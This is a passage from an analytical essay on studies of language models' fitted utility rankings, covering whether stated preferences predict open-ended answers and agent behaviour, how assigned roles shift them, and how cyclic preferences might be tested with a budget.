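Mazeika and colleagues also tested choices outside the two-letter format. They asked the models open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a particular museum, and checked whether the answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models gave that answer more than 60% of the time. The fitted ranking therefore helps predict what a model says elsewhere, but it leaves many answers unexplained. They also placed their usual questions inside long software-engineering logs, and the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini barely changed. But the models were still answering a question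 about preferences, and the surrounding task gave them nothing to gain or lose.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* then uses its fitted rankings in behavioural experiments and reports a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour. Wasson and colleagues cite an earlier study that similarly found that models' reported values did not predict their later moral judgments.

Such gaps are to be expected in long tasks, partly because the user normally supplies the goal. An agent may book flights well regardless of how it answered questions about parrots and poverty. Instructions can also give a model a role. When Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as various politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. A ranking measured without a role may not apply to an agent whose operator has assigned it one.

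Inconsistent answers do not show that an agent will be wasteful either, since it may never have to act on them. The choice tests record separate answers, so a model loses nothing by choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. Within a single task, it might detect this cycle and stop trading, or it might keep paying for exchanges that return it to where it started. Researchers could test this by giving a model a budget, charging it for each exchange in the cycle, and measuring how much it has left.
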